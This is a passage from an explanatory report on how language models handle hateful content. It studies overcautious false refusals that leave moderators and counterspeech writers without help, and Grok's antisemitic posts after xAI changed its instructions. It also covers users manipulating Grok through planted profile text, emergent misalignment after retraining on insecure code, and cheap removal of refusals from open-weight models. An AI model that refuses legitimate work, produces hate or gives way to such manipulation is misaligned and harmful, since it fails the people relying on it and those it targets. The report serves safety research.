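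The ADL suggests that English training data contains far more text that identifies and explains antisemitism, while Persian text more often repeats antisemitic ideas without comment. It says many of the Persian answers mirrored the language they came from, and acknowledges that it applied a Western framework. Its public statements were harsher. According to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said the models had fuelled conspiracy theories about Jews. A few of the quoted answers partly endorse such theories, but most are evasive.

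*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a much larger study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, found a different kind of unevenness. The researchers tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier with 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries and collected more than 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals as "hard moderation", and evasions, disclaimers, ethical objections and misinformation as "soft moderation".

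| Language | Outright refusal | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

These rates pool hate speech with politics, religion, sex and other subjects, and only about a tenth of the statements were hate speech. A higher rate also doesn't mean weaker protection, because the rates include replies that challenge the user. For example, when a user declared that gay people were a burden on society and the model firmly disagreed, Lipphardt and colleagues counted the reply as soft moderation. By that standard, 52.8% of replies to hate speech were moderated, but only 8.5% were outright refusals. Many of the other moderated replies could be the kind of rebuttal that the ADL would reward.

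Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models are too cautious in Zulu. They speculate that models have seen little Zulu text and fall back on evasive answers, and that tokenization may split harmless Zulu words into fragments that resemble forbidden ones. If so, Zulu speakers lose useful answers to questions about politics and religion, while models resist antisemitism too little in Persian. Scarce training data could plausibly cause both problems.

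The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there. The Russian results therefore excluded GPT-4.1, the least moderated model in the study, and gave more weight to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most moderated. Russia's higher rate may reflect which models the researchers could reach rather than how any model treats Russian users.

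### Refusing to remove the hate

People who work against hate are among those harmed when models refuse too readily. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models toxic posts from three English collections and asked them to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. Mixtral's refusal rate depended heavily on the posts. It refused 32.5% of them in one collection but only 3.7% in another. Qwen3 30B refused 2.7% in the third. Im and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it rewrote the post but added moral advice, so some refusals still contained usable text. The models are older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may do better.

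Some of these refusals may be reasonable, although Im and colleagues treat them all as false refusals. Some posts express only hate, such as one that calls a people subhuman, and a rewrite that kept their meaning would be just as hateful in politer words, like the messages that Piot and Parapar had a model reword. But refusing to rewrite a post that complains about housing and adds insults helps nobody, because the model could remove the insults and keep the complaint.

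Im and colleagues compared how often models refused posts on different subjects by dividing each category's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts in that category more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Refused posts were generally more toxic than the rest, but swearing seems to have mattered less. In HateXplain, the collection with the most group names and generally the highest refusal rates, only about 20% of the refused posts contained swear words.

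A likely explanation is that models learn to refuse from examples that pair a group's name with a hostile request. Unless training also includes many harmless requests that name the same groups, models come to treat the name itself as a sign of danger. The ratios can't prove this, because posts about nationality might be nastier than posts about gender. Khorramrouz and Levy's experiment is stronger evidence, because changing only the group's name in a prompt changed the refusal rate. PersonaHate also supports this explanation, because its most cautious models also refused most requests for favourable views of a group.

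Refusals also depend on language. When Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, had the models rewrite them in Chinese, and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The task was the same, so the models had evidently been reacting to the English wording. Fewer refusals help someone cleaning up a forum, but the drop may also mean that the models are less sensitive to hate in Chinese.

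At the reported refusal rates, a moderator with 10,000 posts to rewrite would have to handle between 270 and 3,250 of them by hand. The rate would also vary by topic. If a model refused 20% of posts overall, a ratio of 1.63 would imply refusing about 33% of posts about nationality, and a ratio of 0.81 would imply refusing about 16% of posts about gender. A team dealing with abuse of migrants would therefore get less help than a team using the same model for the same task on sexist posts.

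Missing answers also skew the data researchers collect. A dataset of rewritten posts would contain too few about religion and nationality, and too few of the most toxic ones. A classifier trained on it would see fewer examples of the posts that are hardest for models to handle. Researchers can correct for this if they record every refusal, but not if they leave the failures out, as in the released HateBench data.

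People who write counterspeech (replies that challenge hate) face a similar difficulty because they usually have to quote the post and name the group it attacks. A model that reacts to the quote or the group's name may refuse to help, or lecture them about a post they already oppose. None of these studies measured how often this happens. An early Mistral model reliably rebutted hateful messages once Piot and Parapar instructed it to, which suggests that these failures needn't be common.

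## When the company running the chatbot changes its instructions

Whoever writes a chatbot's system prompt can affect all its conversations at once, while a user who steers it toward hateful content affects only one. Piot and Parapar almost eliminated hateful replies from two older models with a single standing instruction. Instructions can also have the opposite effect. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X soon after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions.

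### Why models defer to the system prompt

Providers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, and *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so with gpt-oss. The usual way to teach this ranking is to show the model many conflicting instructions and train it to follow the higher-ranked one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites Wallace and colleagues (2024) as an example.

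This training is meant to stop users from overriding a company's rules. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to abandon the bank's rules because a customer claims to be the manager. But the model learns to obey instructions based on who gives them, so the training gives a bad instruction in the system prompt as much priority as a good one. The model will resist a bad instruction there only if the provider has also trained in limits that rank above the system prompt, such as OpenAI's rule against hateful content.

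Putting text in the system prompt can affect a model's output even when the text isn't an instruction. *Position is Power* (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user's message, and found more bias when it was in the system prompt. The difference was greater in larger models. The study used measures such as negative sentiment, which is much milder than hateful content.

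But models don't follow the ranking consistently. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a benchmark, IHEval, on which models did sharply worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. *Position, Role or Label?* cites a test of 37 model variants in which whether a model put the system prompt above the user did not predict whether it resisted instructions hidden in material it read while working. That is a concern for Grok, which reads other people's posts before replying to them.

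*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that keeping system prompts secret may undermine users' trust.

### The "white genocide" precedent

xAI both trains Grok and runs the @grok account, which replies to X users who tag it. No separate provider limits what xAI can write in the account's instructions. In February 2025, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said that xAI had reversed it.

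On May 14, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports xAI's statement that an unauthorised change to the account's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In at least one reply, quoted by Czopek, the instruction affected Grok's choice of subject more than its conclusion. Asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok called the genocide claim highly debated, but added that South African courts and officials had called it imagined.

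Grok also cast doubt that month on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) that xAI had blamed this on an unauthorised modification too. An instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously produce doubts about the Holocaust, so either the change was broader than xAI described or something else caused them.

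xAI said that whoever changed the prompt had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Gonzales reported for eWeek. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?* that if a prompt change was the cause, xAI had released it without enough testing.

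### July 2025, step by step

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the instruction about media bias on the morning of July 8.

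xAI later blamed a different change, an update to the code that feeds the @grok account, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7. The update added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement, which singles out three of them. They told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply engagingly, like a human.

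On Tuesday, July 8, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. One widely seen thread concerned a troll account that had a Jewish surname and had mocked children killed in Texas floods. Other users then goaded Grok, and NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust. The members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

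xAI noticed the posts that morning but left the account running until about 3:13 p.m., when it disabled Grok's replies because of growing abuse. The old instructions had been active for about 16 hours. xAI also removed the weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims that day. In the evening the Grok account announced that xAI had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a release it had planned before these events.

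The Grok team apologized late on Friday, July 11, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, rerun simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior, and added monitoring and checks before release. It also said it would publish the account's new system prompt.

Only the weekend's instructions were public, not the old ones. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending politically correct people was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI had begun publishing its prompts after the May incident so that outsiders could check them, but they could not have found this line, which the company blamed in July.

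### Was the model at fault?

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It has fair evidence that a change in instructions set off the posts, but almost none that the model's own weak resistance played no part.

The offensive posts appear to have started only after the prompt edits, according to eWeek, which fits xAI's account. Editing the prompt is also the quickest way to change a chatbot's output, as computer scientists pointed out in May, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said it had identified the three lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It also said that no other service using a Grok model was affected. The lines are consistent with what happened, since an instruction to match a thread's tone would plausibly produce neo-Nazi replies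 in a neo-Nazi thread. Such an instruction gives the last poster's tone the authority of the system prompt.

The fact that the posts stopped is weaker evidence, because xAI stopped them by switching the account off. Within days xAI had also deleted the old instructions, edited the published ones, announced a check for hate speech and introduced a new model, and any of these could have kept the posts from returning.

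The weekend's line allowing politically incorrect claims is better evidence. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI had restored a prompt allowing such claims by July 15, and mentions no second outbreak afterwards. The line therefore probably wasn't enough to cause the posts by itself, which favours xAI's view that the old instructions mattered more.

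But none of these instructions asked Grok to demean anyone, and the old set also told it to seek the truth and stay neutral. A model with strong resistance could have been blunt, even rude, without praising Hitler. xAI partly concedes this when it says the lines led Grok to "ignore its core values" to be engaging. If a request to be engaging can override a model's values, its training didn't establish them very firmly. Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant also describes a fault in the model, or at least in the model and its instructions together.

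Some of the posts contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, according to Engadget. These weaken Musk's explanation more than xAI's, because users can't have manipulated Grok into giving answers they didn't seek, whereas a standing instruction affects every reply. But the instructions xAI disclosed don't mention Jews or Hitler, so the hateful material must have come from the threads, from something else Grok read, or from its training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that the training data included posts from X.

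Solomon Messing, who studies social media at New York University, thought a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to explain the posts. But he said this in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* before the apology, when the only suspect prompt line that was public was the one about politically incorrect claims. A training change remains possible. In June, Musk had asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to train Grok on, and received many false ones. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company had trained the model on any of them by July 8.

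xAI's ablations in effect compared the share of Grok's replies that were hateful with and without the old lines in its system prompt. A large gap would show that the lines affected Grok's replies. To show that the choice of model didn't matter, xAI would also need to find that another model, given the old lines and the same threads, produced about as high a share of hateful replies. Its statement gives no figures for any of these three rates.

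Outsiders can't calculate them without the model weights used on July 8, the complete text the model received, and logs of its replies. The surviving posts are a poor substitute. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of Grok's exchanges on X, warns that moderators may have removed the worst failures before collection, so its toxicity rate is probably too low. The researchers also found conversations by starting from Grok's replies, so they may have missed cases where Grok didn't respond.

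### Similar instructions given to other models

Nobody seems to have published a test of xAI's three lines on other companies' models. The Decoder describes the nearest experiment on Grok itself, in which New York Times reporters used the developer interface to ask it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By the July 11 version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The prompts had a large effect on Grok but didn't fully determine its answers. Because a political slant isn't hateful content, the test can't settle what happened on July 8.

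Experiments on other models suggest that even innocuous instructions affect how readily a model refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models fixed sets of safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They separated a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, *d′*, from its general reluctance to refuse, *c*:

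*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × ( *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*) )

*H* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests it refuses, and *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones has a higher *d′*, and one that refuses more readily has a lower *c*.

Prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests gave an average *c* of 0.302. Prompts that stressed answering directly gave 0.553, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. If *d′* is 2.4, typical of the reported averages, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second lowers refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, and refusals of safe ones from about 7% to 4%. An instruction to be direct can therefore weaken a model's resistance even when the person who wrote it means no harm.

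The choice of model affected both *d′* and *c* far more than the choice of prompt did. But none of the prompts encouraged harmful output, and one that did might have a much larger effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that an instruction's effect depends on the weights. They had small open-weight models continue toxic passages under either a neutral system prompt or one that forbade toxic content. Some were ordinary chat models, and the rest were versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. The table gives average scores from an automatic toxicity scorer.

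| Type of model | Neutral system prompt | System prompt forbidding toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Reasoning learned by reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Reasoning learned from worked examples | 41.9% | 40.9% |

An instruction forbidding toxicity reduced it by about a quarter in the ordinary models but barely affected the models that had learned from worked examples. If the weights determine how well a good instruction works, they probably also determine how much damage a bad one does. The scores cover swearing and other rudeness as well as hate, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to Grok. But the results strongly suggest that the underlying model mattered in July.

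There is also some evidence that users could steer Grok without changing its system prompt. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that CNN's Hadas Gold tried to elicit antisemitic remarks from the paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and got Grok to adopt a white nationalist tone after several attempts. This was one reporter's session, so it can't show how often this would work.

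### Chatbots built to voice extremist views

xAI called the posts of July 8 horrific. Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network known as a hub for extremist content, greeted them with enthusiasm, NPR reports. Gab had released its own chatbots in 2024, including one that played Hitler, and Wired reported that Gab had instructed its default chatbot to deny the Holocaust. With products like these, the application developer wants the hateful output and writes the system prompt to get it.

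An accident like xAI's tends to end once the company notices it. A developer who wants hateful output can keep rewriting the instructions in private until the model stops refusing. Unless the provider steps in, the main obstacle is the model's tendency to refuse such instructions from the developer. Training models to obey the system prompt weakens that tendency unless they are also trained to make exceptions. In most tests of hateful output, the tester acts as a user, not a developer, so the results provide little evidence of how well those exceptions hold.

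A model that refused every system prompt mentioning extremism would block some legitimate uses. A museum might want a chatbot to play a 1930s propagandist for a history lesson, and a company that trains moderators might need realistic examples of abuse. The model can't verify either purpose, but it could still reasonably play a propagandist whose claims the lesson rebuts and decline a standing instruction to present Holocaust denial as fact to everyone who asks.

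The members of Congress asked xAI in their letter whether it planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" version, in which antisemitic comments would be a feature. Outsiders can't always tell from the output alone whether such comments are an accident or a design choice.

### Grok since July 2025

The July posts soon became a problem for Grok 4, despite its new weights and corrected instructions, because they were now part of what it read online. On July 15, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked its surname, had searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, according to Willison (2025). xAI then changed the prompt again, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

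Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive questions. xAI said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). So xAI accepts that some unwanted behaviour needs more than a new prompt. It released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025), so outsiders did not have even the kind of company figures on hateful content that OpenAI publishes.

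Later evidence is mixed and incomplete. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, reports that Grok came last in the ADL's AI Index and that a former engineer has since sued xAI, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found substantial weaknesses in four of six consumer chatbots, including Grok, while Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt. This supports Musk's description of Grok as overly compliant, but the study tested false health claims and did not measure hateful content.

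The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) that in August 2026, users got Grok to call for Musk's killing by planting provocative statements in their X profiles, which Grok then repeated. This was incitement to violence against one person, not hateful content about a protected group, but Grok repeated users' text under its own name, as it had in July 2025. xAI had said after the July incident that it had rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse, but the changes evidently didn't stop users from manipulating Grok through their profiles.

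*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, November 9, 2026) reported that Grok had criticised Musk for associating with a Nazi on X. Criticising a Nazi is a different task from refusing to write like one, so this criticism is little evidence that Grok's resistance has improved.

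## Retraining and open-weight models

A company can reverse a bad system prompt by editing it, because the model's weights stay the same. Retraining changes the weights, including those that produce refusals. When the provider runs the model, customers can retrain it only through a service that the provider controls. Anyone can retrain a downloaded copy, and the provider can't recall it.

### Why retraining removes refusals

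During retraining, the loss depends only on the new examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the loss keeps refusals probable. The model also doesn't have to learn to write hateful text, because safety tuning mostly leaves that ability in place.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a further explanation based on the amount of data. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training text, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. The pretraining text and the much smaller set of safety examples compete for the model's limited capacity. Ji and colleagues derive that when a little new data disturbs the model, its fit to each collection worsens roughly in inverse proportion to the collection's size:

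*N*ₚ × *Δ*ₚ ≈ *N*ₛ × *Δ*ₛ

*N*ₚ and *N*ₛ are the sizes of the pretraining and safety collections, and *Δ*ₚ and *Δ*ₛ measure how much the model's fit to each one worsens. If the pretraining collection is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the safety examples worsens about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation is idealised because it assumes that the model fits the old and new data together, whereas retraining often uses only the new data. But Ji and colleagues also saw models drift back toward their pretrained behaviour in experiments. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when retrained on bad ones. More safety training of the same kind may therefore do little to make the resistance last.

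Removing refusals is also cheap. Münker and Sartori, in *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 with a single graphics processor. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that retraining on even a small amount of harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse, so a company that retrains a model to answer questions about insurance could weaken its resistance to hate without noticing.

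GPT-4chan is a well-known early case of retraining a model on hateful text. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board and used the result to run bots that posted there. Hugging Face, which hosted GPT-4chan, later blocked downloads of it. The episode shows how easily someone could give a model a hateful style, but because GPT-J was a base model with no trained refusals to overcome, it isn't evidence about how well safety training holds.

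### Insecure code and praise of Nazis

Retraining can also make a model express extremist views that were not in the new data. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The retrained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

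The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked after seeing that the answers were interesting. It was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, which is the fairer estimate. Both figures cover every kind of misaligned answer, from sexist remarks to advice on fraud, so the rate of hateful content must have been lower.

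In two control experiments, models trained on secure code showed no broad misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the requests asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions, since a helpful assistant has no reason to add flaws to code without saying so.

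A model that has lost its refusals writes hateful text when asked, whereas an emergently misaligned model may produce it without being asked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats these as separate failures. A test that only counts refusals of hateful requests could miss the second entirely.

The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only the two largest chat models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Smaller models aren't reliably safe, though. Insecure code didn't affect Qwen3-32B, but in a study they cite, the model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

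They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This helps a developer who retrains a model for an innocent purpose, but it doesn't stop someone who wants a misaligned model.

### The "toxic persona" feature

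In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's activity down into about 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen notably after retraining on bad answers. They then boosted each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". Boosting it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the paper's main comparison. The web text that activated it most consisted of quotations from morally dubious people,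 including a Nazi war criminal and a misogynist.

Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining. Retraining on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more probable, and it strengthens the character's other traits too. This would explain how retraining on flawed code can lead a model to praise Nazis, and it fits the evidence that tuning only loosely ties a model to its assistant character.

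Later work supports most of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Boosting a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that retraining also weakens other features, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour. Retraining therefore seems to cause harm partly by strengthening villain-like features and partly by weakening those linked to a helpful assistant.

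Refusal training gave GPT-4o little protection against becoming misaligned through supervised retraining on bad answers. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the version with safety training became less misaligned than the version without it.

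### How far good behaviour returns

A little further training reversed most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, or one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't quite returned to their original levels even after longer training.

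Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide some of the misalignment. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, or on the code first and the conversations afterwards. They then asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt that, like the training data, called for code-style formatting.

| Training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code-style format |
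|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data hid the problem from ordinary tests, but the rate remained high. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, leaving a small rate of 0.41%. But a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have passed all three models.

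Dubiński and colleagues ran another experiment that is relevant to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. They trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code under a system prompt that called it evil. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to get the model to link bad behaviour to the prompt and not adopt it in general. The researchers then tested the model under other system prompts. Misalignment was especially high under a prompt that closely matches two of the three lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of a post. The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

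This is close to a test of xAI's lines on another company's model, and it suggests that the lines do little harm unless something in the weights responds to them. It doesn't show that xAI had trained Grok on bad data. The eight questions were also much milder than the neo-Nazi threads Grok was answering, and those threads might have drawn worse replies from an unaltered GPT-4.1 too.

Providers that sell retraining can screen customers' data, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data that passed a safety monitor could still make a small research model misaligned. Providers therefore also need to test the retrained model, including with prompts that resemble the new data.

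### Two studies of open-weight models

Researchers have also tested open-weight models as released, before anyone retrains them. For the ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers sent ten prompts to each of 17 open-weight models, ten times each, and collected 1,700 responses. Some prompts asked for antisemitic arguments or Holocaust denial, and others for help with explosives or illegal guns. Each model received a "guardrail score":

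*S* = *w*ᵣ*R* + *w*ₑ(1 − *E*) + (1 − *w*ᵣ − *w*ₑ)(1 − *H*)

*R* is the share of responses that refuse, *E* the share that evade the model's rules (for example, by adding "for educational purposes only" and then answering), and *H* the share with harmful content. The weights *w*ᵣ and *w*ₑ varied by prompt. The researchers also scored two closed models. The table gives the highest and lowest scores among the open models, and the score for gpt-oss-20b, which the ADL left out of most of its results because it refused nearly everything.

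| Model | Weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 94 |
| Phi-4 | Open | 84 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 75 |
| Gemma-3 | Open | 57 |

The scores are a poor measure of resistance to hateful content. The ADL detected all three kinds of response by searching for words and phrases, with some human review. Its list of harmful words included "racist" and "discriminate", so a reply that called a stereotype racist could count as harmful, while fluent Holocaust denial might contain none of the listed words. A model that rebutted every antisemitic prompt would also get no credit for refusing. The ADL acknowledges that GPT-5's low score may not reflect worse answers, because OpenAI designed the model to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o refused.

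The results for single prompts are more informative. Models gave harmful answers 68% of the time to a request about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% of the time to a request for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops, and 14% of the time for Holocaust denial. No open model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory, but some may have rebutted the theory. The ADL warns that bad actors can modify open models, but the study didn't modify any. It only tested their responses to prompts, which people can also send to closed models.

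Münker and Sartori tried to elicit antisemitic content from seven popular open-weight models, using adversarial prompts that combined assigned personas with invented conversation histories. They collected 100 outputs from each model, and an automatic classifier gave each output a hate score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.691 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.377 for Llama 3.1 70B, and it ranged from 0.162 to 0.289 for the other five. The outputs included Holocaust denial written in an academic style, some of it citing known deniers as scholars.

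These averages don't show how many outputs were hateful. An average of 0.377 could mean that 38 outputs in 100 were plainly hateful and the rest harmless, or that the classifier gave all of them scores near 0.377. Münker and Sartori also allowed the prompts to be tailored somewhat to each model, which makes the ranking less certain. Still, the quoted material leaves little doubt that the two worst models wrote antisemitic propaganda.

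### Weights, filters or size

Neither study can explain a gap between open and closed models. Münker and Sartori report no results for closed models, and the ADL doesn't say what system prompts or safety settings were in use. PersonaHate found a clearer gap. Five small open-weight models produced hateful text for 11% to 19% of prompts, while three commercial models did so for under 3%. But the commercial models may have had filters around them, and they came from different developers.

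Missing filters can't be the whole explanation. Without a provider's filter, gpt-oss-20b wrote nothing hateful in the HateBench tests, while Mistral's model complied with almost everything. When Khorramrouz and Levy changed the settings of Gemini's adjustable filters, its overall mix of answers stayed almost the same. These filters may catch more in other tests, but a well-trained model can evidently resist familiar prompts without them.

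Size doesn't explain much either. The two models that did worst in Münker and Sartori's test were each the largest in their family. In the ADL study, the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 repeated stereotypes from one prompt, whereas Phi-4, a newer model of about the same size, refused or suggested fairer wording. Very small models also give some nonsensical answers, which a keyword search can easily misjudge.

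Differences between models at release most likely come from how their developers trained them. A fair test would compare open and closed models of similar size and age, with all filters off, on the same hateful requests. Even if the test found no difference, open models would still be easier to misuse, because users can retrain them and run them without monitoring.

### Trying to make resistance last

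Developers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive retraining, a property called tamper resistance. *Deep Ignorance* reports that retraining can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred training steps, often fewer. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity. It worked well against prompts about biological threats but quickly failed when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

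Another method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), simulates retraining attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights to withstand them. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers did not use it because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

The effect of filtering the pretraining data lasted much longer, through 10,000 steps of retraining, but only for knowledge of biological threats. Adding circuit breaking helped against some other attacks. No combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt.

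They also caution that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the biology dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle hardly exists for hateful content, which is freely available online and takes no expertise to recognise.

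Filtering out toxic text didn't consistently protect models against retraining, and these researchers found that a few examples in the prompt could still get models trained on the filtered text to comply with harmful requests. Tamper resistance has therefore made real progress against dangers that depend on rare facts, but very little against those that depend on a model's willingness to write something.

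### The case for open release

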